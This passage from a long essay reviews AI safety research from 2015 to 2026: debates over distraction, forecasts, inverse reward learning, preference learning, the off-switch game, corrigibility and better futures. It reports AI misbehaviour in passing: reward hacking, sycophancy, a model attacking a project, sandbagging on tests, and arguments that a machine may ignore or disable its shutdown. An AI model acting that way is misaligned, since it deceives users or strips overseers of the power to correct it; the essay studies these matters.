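The charge that long-term risks are a distraction soon spread. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and compared such talk to a magician's sleight of hand. Price replied that people can care about both kinds of risk, though he conceded that time and money are finite. A milder version of the charge comes from AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that monitors automated decisions. In *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the group says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects that superintelligence receives outsized attention while existing models urgently need governing.

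### Whether one worry crowds out another

The critics assume that attention to one kind of risk comes at the expense of the other. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, points out that it could also increase attention to the other. Suppose that governments and donors spend $100 million a year on the effects of AI, with $20 million going to existential risk and the rest to present harms. Alarming headlines then raise spending on existential risk to $50 million. If the total is fixed, present harms lose $30 million. If the headlines also persuade people that AI deserves more study and the total rises to $150 million, present harms gain $20 million. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why testing the critics' assumption would require measuring how much total spending changes.

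Häggström, a mathematician who works mostly on AI safety, describes a study by Grunewald of what happened after the warnings of spring 2023. Attention and resources for AI ethics, the field that deals with present harms, grew substantially during the rest of that year. This is weak evidence that the warnings helped, because ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier and everything to do with AI was getting more attention. AI ethics might have gained even more without the warnings.

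Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on the public in three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people (9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain). Some participants saw five headlines, with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

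The existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first survey and by 0.25 in the third. They also raised the rating of its capability to cause immediate harm, by 0.18 in the first survey and by a statistically doubtful 0.12 in the third. Every group in the third survey considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

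In the second survey, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. They ran the third survey partly to check the result, and found no such effect among 4,800 people. The title of their article is therefore slightly stronger than the text, where they say they found no consistent evidence of distraction. In a press release from the University of Zurich, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes much further, saying that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

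The experiments can't support such a general conclusion. Participants read five headlines once, whereas the critics were complaining about months of coverage. More importantly, people can rate two risks nine out of ten each, but they have to divide their time between them. Participants also thought that existential and immediate harms would have about equal impact if they happened. That is strange if existential harm means the end of humanity, and it suggests that such ratings are a poor guide to how people would divide a budget.

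Whether long-term research takes money from work on present harms depends on where the money would have gone otherwise. If AI researchers had not persuaded Musk that safety was important, he would probably not have spent his $10 million on studying biased loan software instead. Time is easier to divert, because a doctoral student writes only one thesis and a parliamentary committee that spends months on superintelligence has less time for facial recognition. The critics therefore have a stronger case about the time of officials and young researchers than about public opinion or donations from billionaires worried about AI.

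Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns warning of extinction have not mobilised people for long, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, people who want more long-term research have a self-interested reason to take present harms seriously.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" hide

Part of the quarrel comes from its vocabulary. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that people use the two labels for at least four different things:

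- *Capabilities*: whether the research is about current AI or much more advanced AI.
- *Impacts*: whether it is about immediate effects or effects much further into the future.
- *Certainty*: whether the problem is well understood or speculative.
- *Extremity*: whether it is about effects of any size or only very large ones.

All four are matters of degree. They often go together, which is why the labels seem natural, but they don't always. Two projects that most people would call long-term differ on nearly all of them. One is the plan by Fallenstein's team, from the first grants in 2015, to build toy models of machines that don't resist correction. The other is AISI's 2026 investigation of why Mythos 5 attacked an open-source project.

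| Dimension | Toy models of correctable machines | Investigation of Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Much more advanced AI | A current model |
| Impacts | Mostly far in the future | Immediate, with lessons for later models |
| Certainty | Speculative, since nobody had built such a machine | Fairly certain, since the attack happened |
| Extremity | Very large | Small in this case, but possibly large in a more capable system |

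An objection to the first project may not apply to the second. Someone who dislikes speculation can reject the toy models and still support the investigation. Programmers who maintain open-source software already have a stake in the investigation.

Prunkl and Whittlestone were most concerned about work that the two labels leave out, especially research on the lasting effects of AI that already exists. Suppose that a bank's software wrongly turns down mortgage applications from one part of a city. Families there can't buy homes, and thirty years later their children inherit less. Because the system is ordinary and its first effects are immediate, researchers who think "long-term" means superintelligence may overlook the lasting damage, and so may those who think of bias as a problem for today.

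The distinction between capabilities and impacts also became more useful as AI improved. Häggström wanted to drop the term "long-term" for work on existential risk, because by 2024 many experts thought the AI that could pose such a risk might arrive within the decade.

Clearer terms won't end the disagreement. Prunkl and Whittlestone trace some of it to moral views, such as whether we owe more to people alive now or should help the worst off first. Some of it also depends on how fast AI will progress and whether anyone can do useful work on distant problems. But people who know they disagree about the speed of progress can look at evidence, which is more useful than accusing each other of not caring.

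### The case for working together

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argue that people who work on AI's near-term and long-term effects have practical reasons to take each other's work seriously. Those who worry about the distant future should care about today's policies because "Technology can exhibit strong path dependence" (quoted in Price), meaning that decisions made now limit the choices people have later. For instance, if a government requires companies to report AI systems that leak bank details and sets up an office to take the reports, the same office can later take reports of systems that tamper with their own monitoring. Without that office, the government will have to start from nothing when the stakes are higher. People who work on present harms can in turn use the forecasts and contingency plans that long-term researchers produce.

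The two sides can support the same policy for different reasons. *Bridging the gap* borrows from law the idea of an *incompletely theorised agreement*, in which people agree on a decision but not on the principles behind it, as judges can when they reach the same verdict. For example, the Future of Life Institute and its fiercest critics both wanted watermarks for synthetic media in 2023.

Not all the work overlaps like this. Proving things about machines that rewrite themselves and raising the pay of workers who earn two dollars an hour don't help each other, so a foundation with one grant left would still have to choose between them.

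## What became of the forecasts and the early research, 2016 to 2026

By the end of 2026, almost twelve years after the open letter, enough time had passed to check some of the forecasts behind the claim that the research was too early, and to judge the research by its results.

### The forecasts

Ng first used "hundreds of years" as a guess about when AI might turn evil. When Splinter asked him in 2015 whether he expected sentient AI within 40 years, he gave no date but guessed that creative computers might be hundreds of years away. In 2019 he told Stanford News that general intelligence might take hundreds or thousands of years, and that nobody saw a clear way to get there.

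Etzioni's cutoff was 25 years, which from his 2016 survey runs to 2041. According to AI Impacts, he gave the fellows Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. No AI system had met that standard by 2026, so the 80 fellows, none of whom expected superintelligence within ten years, were right about the first decade.

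Russell was one of the strongest advocates of starting early, but he expected superintelligence later than most of his colleagues did. In his 2020 debate with Pinker for the Future of Life Institute, he said that most experts put it around the middle of the century, and that he would be "reasonably confident saying by the end of this century". He also expected machines to understand language, at least in a simplified sense, during the 2020s, but thought this would take a mixture of deep learning and older methods based on logic and probability. Pinker thought deep learning had in some ways already hit a wall. His example was a search for music players without a camera, which returned discussions of the players' cameras. ChatGPT, released two and a half years later, relied almost entirely on deep learning and handled such requests easily.

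On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. Earlier that year, Anthropic had reported that Claude could not settle the hypothesis, though the attempt led to a new result on a related problem. The proof still needed an expert to guide Claude through months of repeated work, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

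AI was also speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. AP (2026) made the broader claim that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but AI may improve more slowly at work without clear right answers. Readers can't check much of METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

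Google DeepMind was more reserved about its own progress in October, saying it had seen no significant acceleration, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. At the end of November, however, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) quoted the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, as calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The term here referred to AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, whereas Good had imagined machines that did the designing themselves.

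About 14 years remain until 2041, Etzioni's horizon. If METR's figure held, progress at twice the old rate would bring 28 years' worth of progress at the old rate by then. The ends of METR's range would give about 15 or 41 years' worth. This is only an illustration, because METR studied one company and nobody knows whether the pace will last.

These developments refute the claim that very capable AI was too far off in 2015 to be worth preparing for. A field that takes a decade to build had to start around the time of the open letter to be ready for the systems of 2026. But the guesses about superintelligence by Russell and most of the fellows Etzioni surveyed could still prove right.

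Hanson's argument that useful work starts from a concrete design also holds up. Few people in 2015 expected the most capable AI to come from programs that predict the next word of a text, so early research aimed at some other kind of machine could have been useless.

### Learning goals from behaviour

In 2015 Russell and colleagues suggested that machines could learn what people value through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. The method was one of the field's main hopes, and Ng, one of the best-known sceptics, had helped to invent it. He and Russell wrote one of the first papers on it, *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Ng's group at Stanford later used related methods to teach model helicopters aerobatics from an expert pilot's flights.

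Ng and Russell had already found the main difficulty, which is that many goals explain the same behaviour. Someone who walks to work may want exercise, dislike buses or be saving the fare. Mistakes make this worse, because a chess player who loses may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, so researchers also have to assume something about how people make mistakes.

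The most interesting later result concerned the off switch. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues analysed a robot that is unsure what its owner wants in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Let U be the value to the owner of some action. The robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the owner decide. An owner who knows U will allow the action only when U is above zero, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), and

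E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the value of the better option, acting or switching off. Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. On average, acting is worth 2, switching off 0, and waiting 6. The robot's own uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to leave the off switch alone.

The advantage disappears if the robot is certain what the owner wants, and it shrinks if the owner makes mistakes. With an error rate of e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so this robot should ignore an owner who is wrong more than 40% of the time. A very capable machine might well estimate that people are wrong that often.

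This partly answers the 2015 question of how to design a machine that accepts correction, but companies did not build their chat models this way. Google engineers used inverse reinforcement learning for a purpose that had little to do with safety, which was to improve route suggestions in Google Maps. They applied it to the routes drivers actually take, and the app's suggestions then matched people's choices 16 to 24% better (Barnes et al., 2023, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*).

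### Learning goals from comparisons

Preference learning was far more successful. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a simulated robot to do things that people can recognise but can't easily define, such as a backflip. Their method works like this:

1. The robot tries out movements, more or less at random to begin with, and the system cuts the results into clips a second or two long.
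2. A person watches two clips and picks the one that looks more like a backflip.
3. A second neural network, the *reward model*, learns to score clips in a way that predicts the person's choices.
4. The robot practises by trial and error to get high scores from the reward model.
5. The person compares clips of the new behaviour, and the cycle repeats.

If two clips have total scores R₁ and R₂, the reward model's estimate of the chance that the person prefers the first is

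P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Equal scores give each clip a predicted 50% chance of being picked. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. When the person picks the clip with the lower score, training raises that clip's score relative to the other's.

The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The method's main weakness also appeared immediately. In another task, a simulated hand was meant to grasp an object, but because the person judged it from the camera image, it learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only seemed to be grasping it.

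Researchers at OpenAI then applied the method to text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) had people compare passages written by GPT-2. They also penalised the model for drifting too far from ordinary English, since it might otherwise produce gibberish that the reward model scored highly. During one overnight training run, a coding error reversed the sign of the scores, and the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text, which people had rated worst. The researchers were asleep and discovered the error only after training had finished, an example of Wiener's warning that people may react too slowly to stop a machine.

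The decisive step was *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the answers a model produced. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on this feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way and released it in November 2022.

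Developers still use preference learning, often with an AI system making many of the comparisons according to written principles. It is the clearest practical success of the early research, but it trains a system to produce what people approve of, and people sometimes approve of flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of releasing it because the model had begun to praise users for almost anything. The method is also least reliable on work too difficult for people to judge, which is where long-term researchers most need it.

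### The five problems of 2016

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues tried to turn worries about accidents into experiments that ordinary machine learning researchers could run. They used a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems.

| Problem | Example | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | The robot knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster | Penalties for needless changes work in simple games, but have had little influence on chat models |
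| Reward hacking | It covers a mess so that it can't see any | Unsolved, and common enough for developers to measure |
| Scalable oversight | Nobody has time to check everything it throws away | AI systems help to check each other's work, with uneven reliability |
| Safe exploration | It tries a wet mop on an electrical socket | Developers mostly let systems practise in simulations and isolated computers |
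| Changed conditions | It uses habits learned in an office on a factory floor | Unsolved |

The list is still relevant, even though its example was a household robot and the systems that later cheated on tests were language models. Most of the remedies have proved less useful. Researchers spent years on formulas to stop a program from disturbing its surroundings in a small grid of squares, but developers of chat models made more progress by training on human judgements of good behaviour.

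Scalable oversight has had more promising results. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, because a flaw is easier to see when somebody points it out. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested the idea in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters could read and quote from a story, and the judges had to answer questions about it without reading it. Human judges got 88% of the answers right after a debate and 60% without help. This is encouraging, but anyone could have settled these arguments by reading the story, and the hard cases are those that no person could settle.

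Companies now also cover these subjects in reports on their products. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one model, has sections on controlling AI and on whether the model recognised tests and deliberately did badly, a possibility few companies would have thought to test for in 2015.

### Proofs about machines, and proofs by them

Verification was first on the 2015 list, and progress on proving properties of neural networks has been slow. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved that some small networks for preventing aircraft collisions, each with 300 artificial neurons, always gave suitable advice in certain situations. They also showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Large language models have billions of weights, and nobody can write a requirement such as "doesn't mislead the user" as a formula to prove.

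Checking what AI produces has gone much better. Alpöge released his proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It fills about 17 million lines, and according to Torres the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so no person could have refereed it in the usual way. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, after four checks:

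- that the formal statement of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it
- that the code runs through the computer without errors
- that the theorem it proves is that statement
- that several independent checking programs accept the proof

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own checks and found no errors in any of the 175,187 files. People therefore knew the proof was right before they understood it. Rubinstein also began a guide for human readers. His 265-page draft of 22 November still assumes thirteen hypotheses without proving them, though the Lean version has no such gaps.

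This is close to what the 2015 programme hoped for, because people can trust the answer without trusting the AI. But this depends on the first check, which Russell and colleagues called validity. Experts had agreed on a precise statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before Claude proved it, but they have no precise statement of what makes a machine's effects good. Lean also owes little to AI safety research, since it began at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for checking programs and mathematics.

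### The mathematical theory of agents

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took the opposite approach to Amodei and colleagues, looking for a theory that would apply to any design. Its researchers thought that people didn't understand goals, reasoning and choice well enough to say what an aligned machine would be.

Some of the results are impressive mathematics. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The probabilities act as prices in a betting market, set so that no trader with a practical strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. For a digit of π too remote to compute, the method will eventually put the chance of a 7 at about 10%, but it is far too slow to use.

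Other early papers were useful failures. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues tried to give a machine goals that would make it accept a shutdown button, but they published the problem without a solution. If the goals reward the task more than shutdown, the machine has a reason to disable the button, and if they reward shutdown more, it has a reason to press the button itself. The researchers tried balancing the two rewards so that the machine would do equally well whether or not anybody pressed the button, but that gave it no reason to keep the button working.

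Open Philanthropy recommended grants to MIRI of about $2.1 million over two years in 2019 and another $7.7 million in 2020. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it had shifted its priorities during 2023 to policy and public communication. It now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It continued some technical research but no longer expected such research to succeed in time.

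Hanson could take this as support, since the researchers had no concrete design and their theory has had hardly any effect on later AI systems. MIRI's leaders could reply that the theory needed more time than it got, which is an argument for starting even earlier. The history fits both accounts. The researchers' description of the problem did spread. *Corrigibility* gave researchers a word for something they later wanted from language models, and Anthropic says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, though it does not use a theorem about the machine's goals to do this.

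### Whether good training carries over

By 2026 the central difficulty was a new form of the last problem on the 2016 list. A developer can train a system to behave well in the situations she thinks of, but people will use it in others. Lauro Langosco and colleagues gave a simple example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program still played skilfully but often ran past the coin to the right-hand end, because it had learned the wrong goal.

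In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from being tempted. It also helped to train them on stories about AI systems that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic explains how it wants Claude to act. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score too, but not the results of separate audits.

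The last result shows a risk in measurement as well as training, because a company that trained on cases like its test and then checked only that test would wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Lindsey was describing the usual result, while Kutasov and colleagues showed in a few experiments on older models that some kinds of training carry over much better than others. Developers in 2026 therefore had methods that worked in many cases, but they could not reliably predict where those methods would fail.

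### Whether the research backfires

Preference learning also gave critics their best example of alignment research doing harm. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that it made ChatGPT polite enough for customers, governments and the press to accept, and that the product's success helped start a race towards superintelligence. He says alignment brings dangerous capabilities closer by making AI more attractive to buy.

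Nielsen doesn't want uncontrolled machines either. He compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength, which helps up to a point but isn't the same as swimming fast. Even a perfectly obedient AI could help someone design a virus, and people can remove the safeguards. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model much more helpful with pandemic agents. Nielsen would therefore prefer people to strengthen governments, laws and defences outside the AI companies.

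Christiano had answered part of this in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. He argued that simpler methods, such as imitating good answers, would have made chat models nearly as useful. He also argued that holding RLHF back would have hidden what the models could do, making change come later and more abruptly. If simpler methods would have worked nearly as well, RLHF did little to start the race, but it also did less for safety than its admirers say.

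Nielsen's argument has a similar weakness. He says that companies pay for alignment because it sells. If so, they would have done much of the work without the safety researchers, who therefore contributed little to the race. His objection is strongest against outside donors who pay for research that improves a product. It hardly applies to research that finds faults, which is more likely to delay a release.

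In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne make a more general argument, comparing safety measures to chalk given to a climber who is bound to fall. The argument's premises are that a serious failure is certain, that it will probably be worse the more powerful AI is when it happens, and that safety measures postpone it. They discuss three kinds of reply, which they call optimism, mitigation and holism.

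Optimists deny that a serious failure is certain. Their argument requires safety to improve faster than the danger grows, because if safety measures only make disasters rarer, AI will have longer to become more powerful before the next one. Cappelen and his colleagues doubt that safety will improve that fast, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and because safety requires precision, which is harder than destruction. They add that even if safety and danger grow at the same rate, danger will sometimes get ahead by chance. These are good reasons to expect failures, but weaker reasons to be certain of a catastrophic one.

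People who favour mitigation argue that a later failure need not be worse, since a climber who falls from high up into a net can be hurt less than one who falls from lower down without one. Cappelen and his colleagues answer that nets depend on the same fallible people, and that even a measure that leaves the average date of failure unchanged can do harm by making the date less predictable. Suppose damage grows with the square of time. A failure that is certain in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If it is equally likely in year 5 or year 15, the average damage is (25 + 225)/2, or 125. They concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because handles make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down. Many AI safeguards similarly serve both purposes. For example, a monitor that can stop an agent prevents some failures and cuts others short.

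Holists object to counting only the first failure. Cappelen and his colleagues imagine a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If someone can save only the village, the first successful attack kills fifteen times as many people, but she still saves 2,000 lives. Cappelen's group replies that losing the village might have warned the town. On their figures, letting the village die would save more lives on average if the warning gave the town more than a one in fifteen chance of escaping.

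The last reply correctly points out that preventing small accidents deprives people of warnings. But research can supply warnings without the accidents. Developers learned a good deal about a dangerous tendency from the British test of July 2026, and the institute found no resulting harm. The climber argument is therefore a much stronger objection to safety work that keeps a system running and hides its faults than to work that reveals faults before they do much harm.

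### Whether the results would have come anyway

The useful results count in favour of early research only if they would otherwise have come later or not at all. Preference learning would probably have come anyway. Computer scientists had trained programs on human feedback before 2017 for reasons unrelated to long-term safety, and any company with a chat model would have wanted it to follow instructions. The safety researchers may have brought the method forward by a few years. Christiano received one of the first grants in 2015, and he and his colleagues had five years of practice with the method by the time OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

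Hardly anyone besides MIRI was proving theorems about shutdown buttons for hypothetical agents, so the early funding probably did a lot to make that work possible. The work has so far had little effect on how AI systems behave.

This pattern is unsurprising, because companies pay for what improves their products. The most widely used result is therefore a poor measure of what the early funding achieved. A better measure is useful work that companies have little reason to do thoroughly themselves, such as looking for reasons why a product might be dangerous. In 2026 Anthropic published its own account of the risks from AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning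 threshold. That judgement required people who had spent years learning to measure what AI systems can do and who did not work for Anthropic.

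## From preventing harm to studying good outcomes, 2017 to 2026

Most early research on the long-term effects of AI was about preventing failures, such as a machine that prevents people from switching it off. But a society could avoid every such failure and still let a few people keep all the gains. Some researchers therefore argue that people should also study which long-run outcomes are good and how to reach them.

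### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought more than 100 researchers to Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years earlier, to agree on principles for AI. They kept only those that at least 90% of participants supported. The first of the 23 *Asilomar AI Principles* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) is that research should aim to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". Conn (2017), in *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that all the other principles derive from this one. About 5,700 people signed the principles, including Russell, Musk and Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of Anthropic.

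Some of the other principles go well beyond safety. The second calls for research on how to increase prosperity through automation while people keep their "resources and purpose", and on which values AI should have. The last says that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals". The 2015 research programme had raised some of these questions, but the principles made good outcomes the purpose of the whole field.

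These principles were easy to agree on because they were so general. A socialist and a libertarian can both sign the principle that AI's prosperity should be shared broadly, yet disagree about the taxes that might achieve it.

### Russell's picture of abundance

In his 2022 essay Russell described what success might bring. He left out immortality and faster-than-light travel and considered a more prosaic goal, which was to give everyone on Earth the living standard of a person at the 88th percentile in the United States. This would take an almost tenfold increase in the world economy, from $76 trillion a year to $750 trillion. If one discounts future income at 5% a year, the extra $674 trillion a year is worth

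$674 trillion ÷ 0.05 ≈ $13.5 quadrillion

Russell argued that AI that could do any job would make existing technology much cheaper to use, even without revolutionary inventions, because a project would no longer need layers of specialists and contractors. In principle, everyone could have an organisation of software agents and robots able to design a bridge or cook dinner for a hundred guests. Services that only the rich can afford would become nearly free, as has happened with long-distance calls, which cost $75 for three minutes from New York to London in 1927.

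He expected some things, including land and human attention, to become relatively more expensive. A family might get a house built for almost nothing but be unable to afford the land for it. He also warned that companies, elites or countries might hoard the technology. His figures show how much people could gain, but not who would gain or whether they would live well.

### Preparing for more than alignment

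William MacAskill, an Oxford-trained philosopher, and Fin Moorhouse work at Forethought, a small research organisation in Oxford. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) they argued against the view that everything depends on alignment. People who hold that view think that if alignment fails, humanity loses control for good, and if it succeeds, AI will solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse's reply has four premises:

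1. Once AI can do the work of human researchers, it will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.
2. Such rapid progress will force people to make decisions that are hard to reverse, for example about who controls the AI and who owns resources in space.
3. People and their institutions will not speed up nearly as much as the technology.
4. Aligned AI will come too late to help with some of these decisions.

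They conclude that people should start preparing for these decisions now, as well as working on alignment.

They support the first premise with a growth model. They estimate that the computing power available for running AI grows 2.5-fold a year, and that each unit of it achieves about ten times as much as the year before. Together, these make AI's research effort grow 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% a year for human researchers. Even after allowing for ideas getting harder to find and researchers duplicating each other's work, the model requires only about a 600-fold increase in research effort to fit a century of progress into a decade. In their conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year after AI matches human researchers, or nearly ten-million-fold in ten years.

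That leaves a wide margin, which is necessary because the simple model counts only thinking and leaves out slow experiments such as drug trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that AI would choose better experiments, and that some fields, such as mathematics, hardly need any. AI's proofs in 2026 support their claim about mathematics. But METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which is far short of a tenfold acceleration across all technology. That estimate isn't a direct test of the premise, since AI had not yet replaced the company's researchers.

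To illustrate the third premise, they imagine the events of the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, one of the negotiators, wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a course "filled with far more risks".

The fourth premise is a reply to the objection that later AI systems will be better placed to deal with these problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that objection for much work, such as searching for new drugs, which there is little point in doing by hand if AI will soon do it far faster. But someone who has used AI to seize control of a country won't use a later system to give up that control, and negotiating new treaties and training officials both take years.

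Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them, because the first fifth of that wealth would benefit a country far more than the last fifth. Both might therefore agree in advance to share, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to keep the agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard.

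### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill went further in a series of essays that begins with Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025). He separates the chance that humanity survives, meaning that it avoids extinction or a permanent loss of control, from how good the future is if it does. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, put the argument more formally. Its premises are:

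1. The expected value of the future is roughly S × F, where S is the chance of surviving this century and F is the value of the future given survival.
2. F is much further below its maximum than S is.
3. Far fewer people are working to raise F.
4. Work on F has a reasonable chance of succeeding.

They conclude that improving the future is about as high a priority as making sure there is one. Both numbers run from 0 to 1. An F of 1 means the best feasible future, which they define as one so good that there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a better one.

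MacAskill illustrates the second premise with an S of 80% and an F of 10%, which he says are close to his own views.

| Change | S | F | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% | 8% | – |
| Survival becomes one point more likely | 81% | 10% | 8.1% | 0.1 points |
| The future given survival becomes one point better | 80% | 11% | 8.8% | 0.8 points |
| Survival becomes certain | 100% | 10% | 10% | 2 points |
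| The future given survival becomes a quarter better | 80% | 12.5% | 10% | 2 points |
| The future given survival becomes the best feasible | 80% | 100% | 80% | 72 points |

On these figures, completely solving the second problem is worth 36 times as much as solving the first, and improving the future by a quarter is worth as much as removing every risk to survival.

The result depends heavily on the 10%. In general, the ratio of the two gains is

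S(1 − F) / F(1 − S)

which is greater than 1 only when S is greater than F. If F is 70% instead of 10%, the ratio falls from 36 to 1.7. If F is 90%, it falls to 0.4, and survival is the bigger problem.

People who think that more good lives are always better have reason to choose a low F, because even a peaceful and prosperous Earth would achieve only a tiny fraction of what a civilisation spread across many galaxies could. But people who mainly want everyone on Earth to be safe, free and comfortable may think such a world is most of the way to the best one. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts and still give F values of 1% and 70%.

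MacAskill and Trammell also argue that saving the world is worth less than it seems, because a world that needs saving is probably badly run. Suppose our world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has an F of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, and the badly run one has an F of 1% and a 38% risk. The average F is then 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, the world they saved has a 95% chance of being the badly run one, so its expected F is only 1.9%.

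The calculation is correct, but it assumes that a badly run world stays badly run after a narrow escape. Yet a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had a teleprinter hotline and a treaty banning most nuclear tests.

MacAskill and Trammell are least confident about the fourth premise. They guess that work on F is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on S. Multiplying 10 by the 36 in the example gives 360, so an extra hour on F would do more good than one on S unless progress on F were at least 360 times harder. They claim only that the two kinds of work are comparable, and give good reasons for caution. A single laboratory can study alignment, but agreements about space or the rights of digital minds need many governments. Results may also arrive after the decisions they were meant to inform. And a problem may be neglected because nobody has found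 anything useful to do about it, which was Garfinkel's worry about trying to improve the industrial revolution in 1780.

### Who decides what is good

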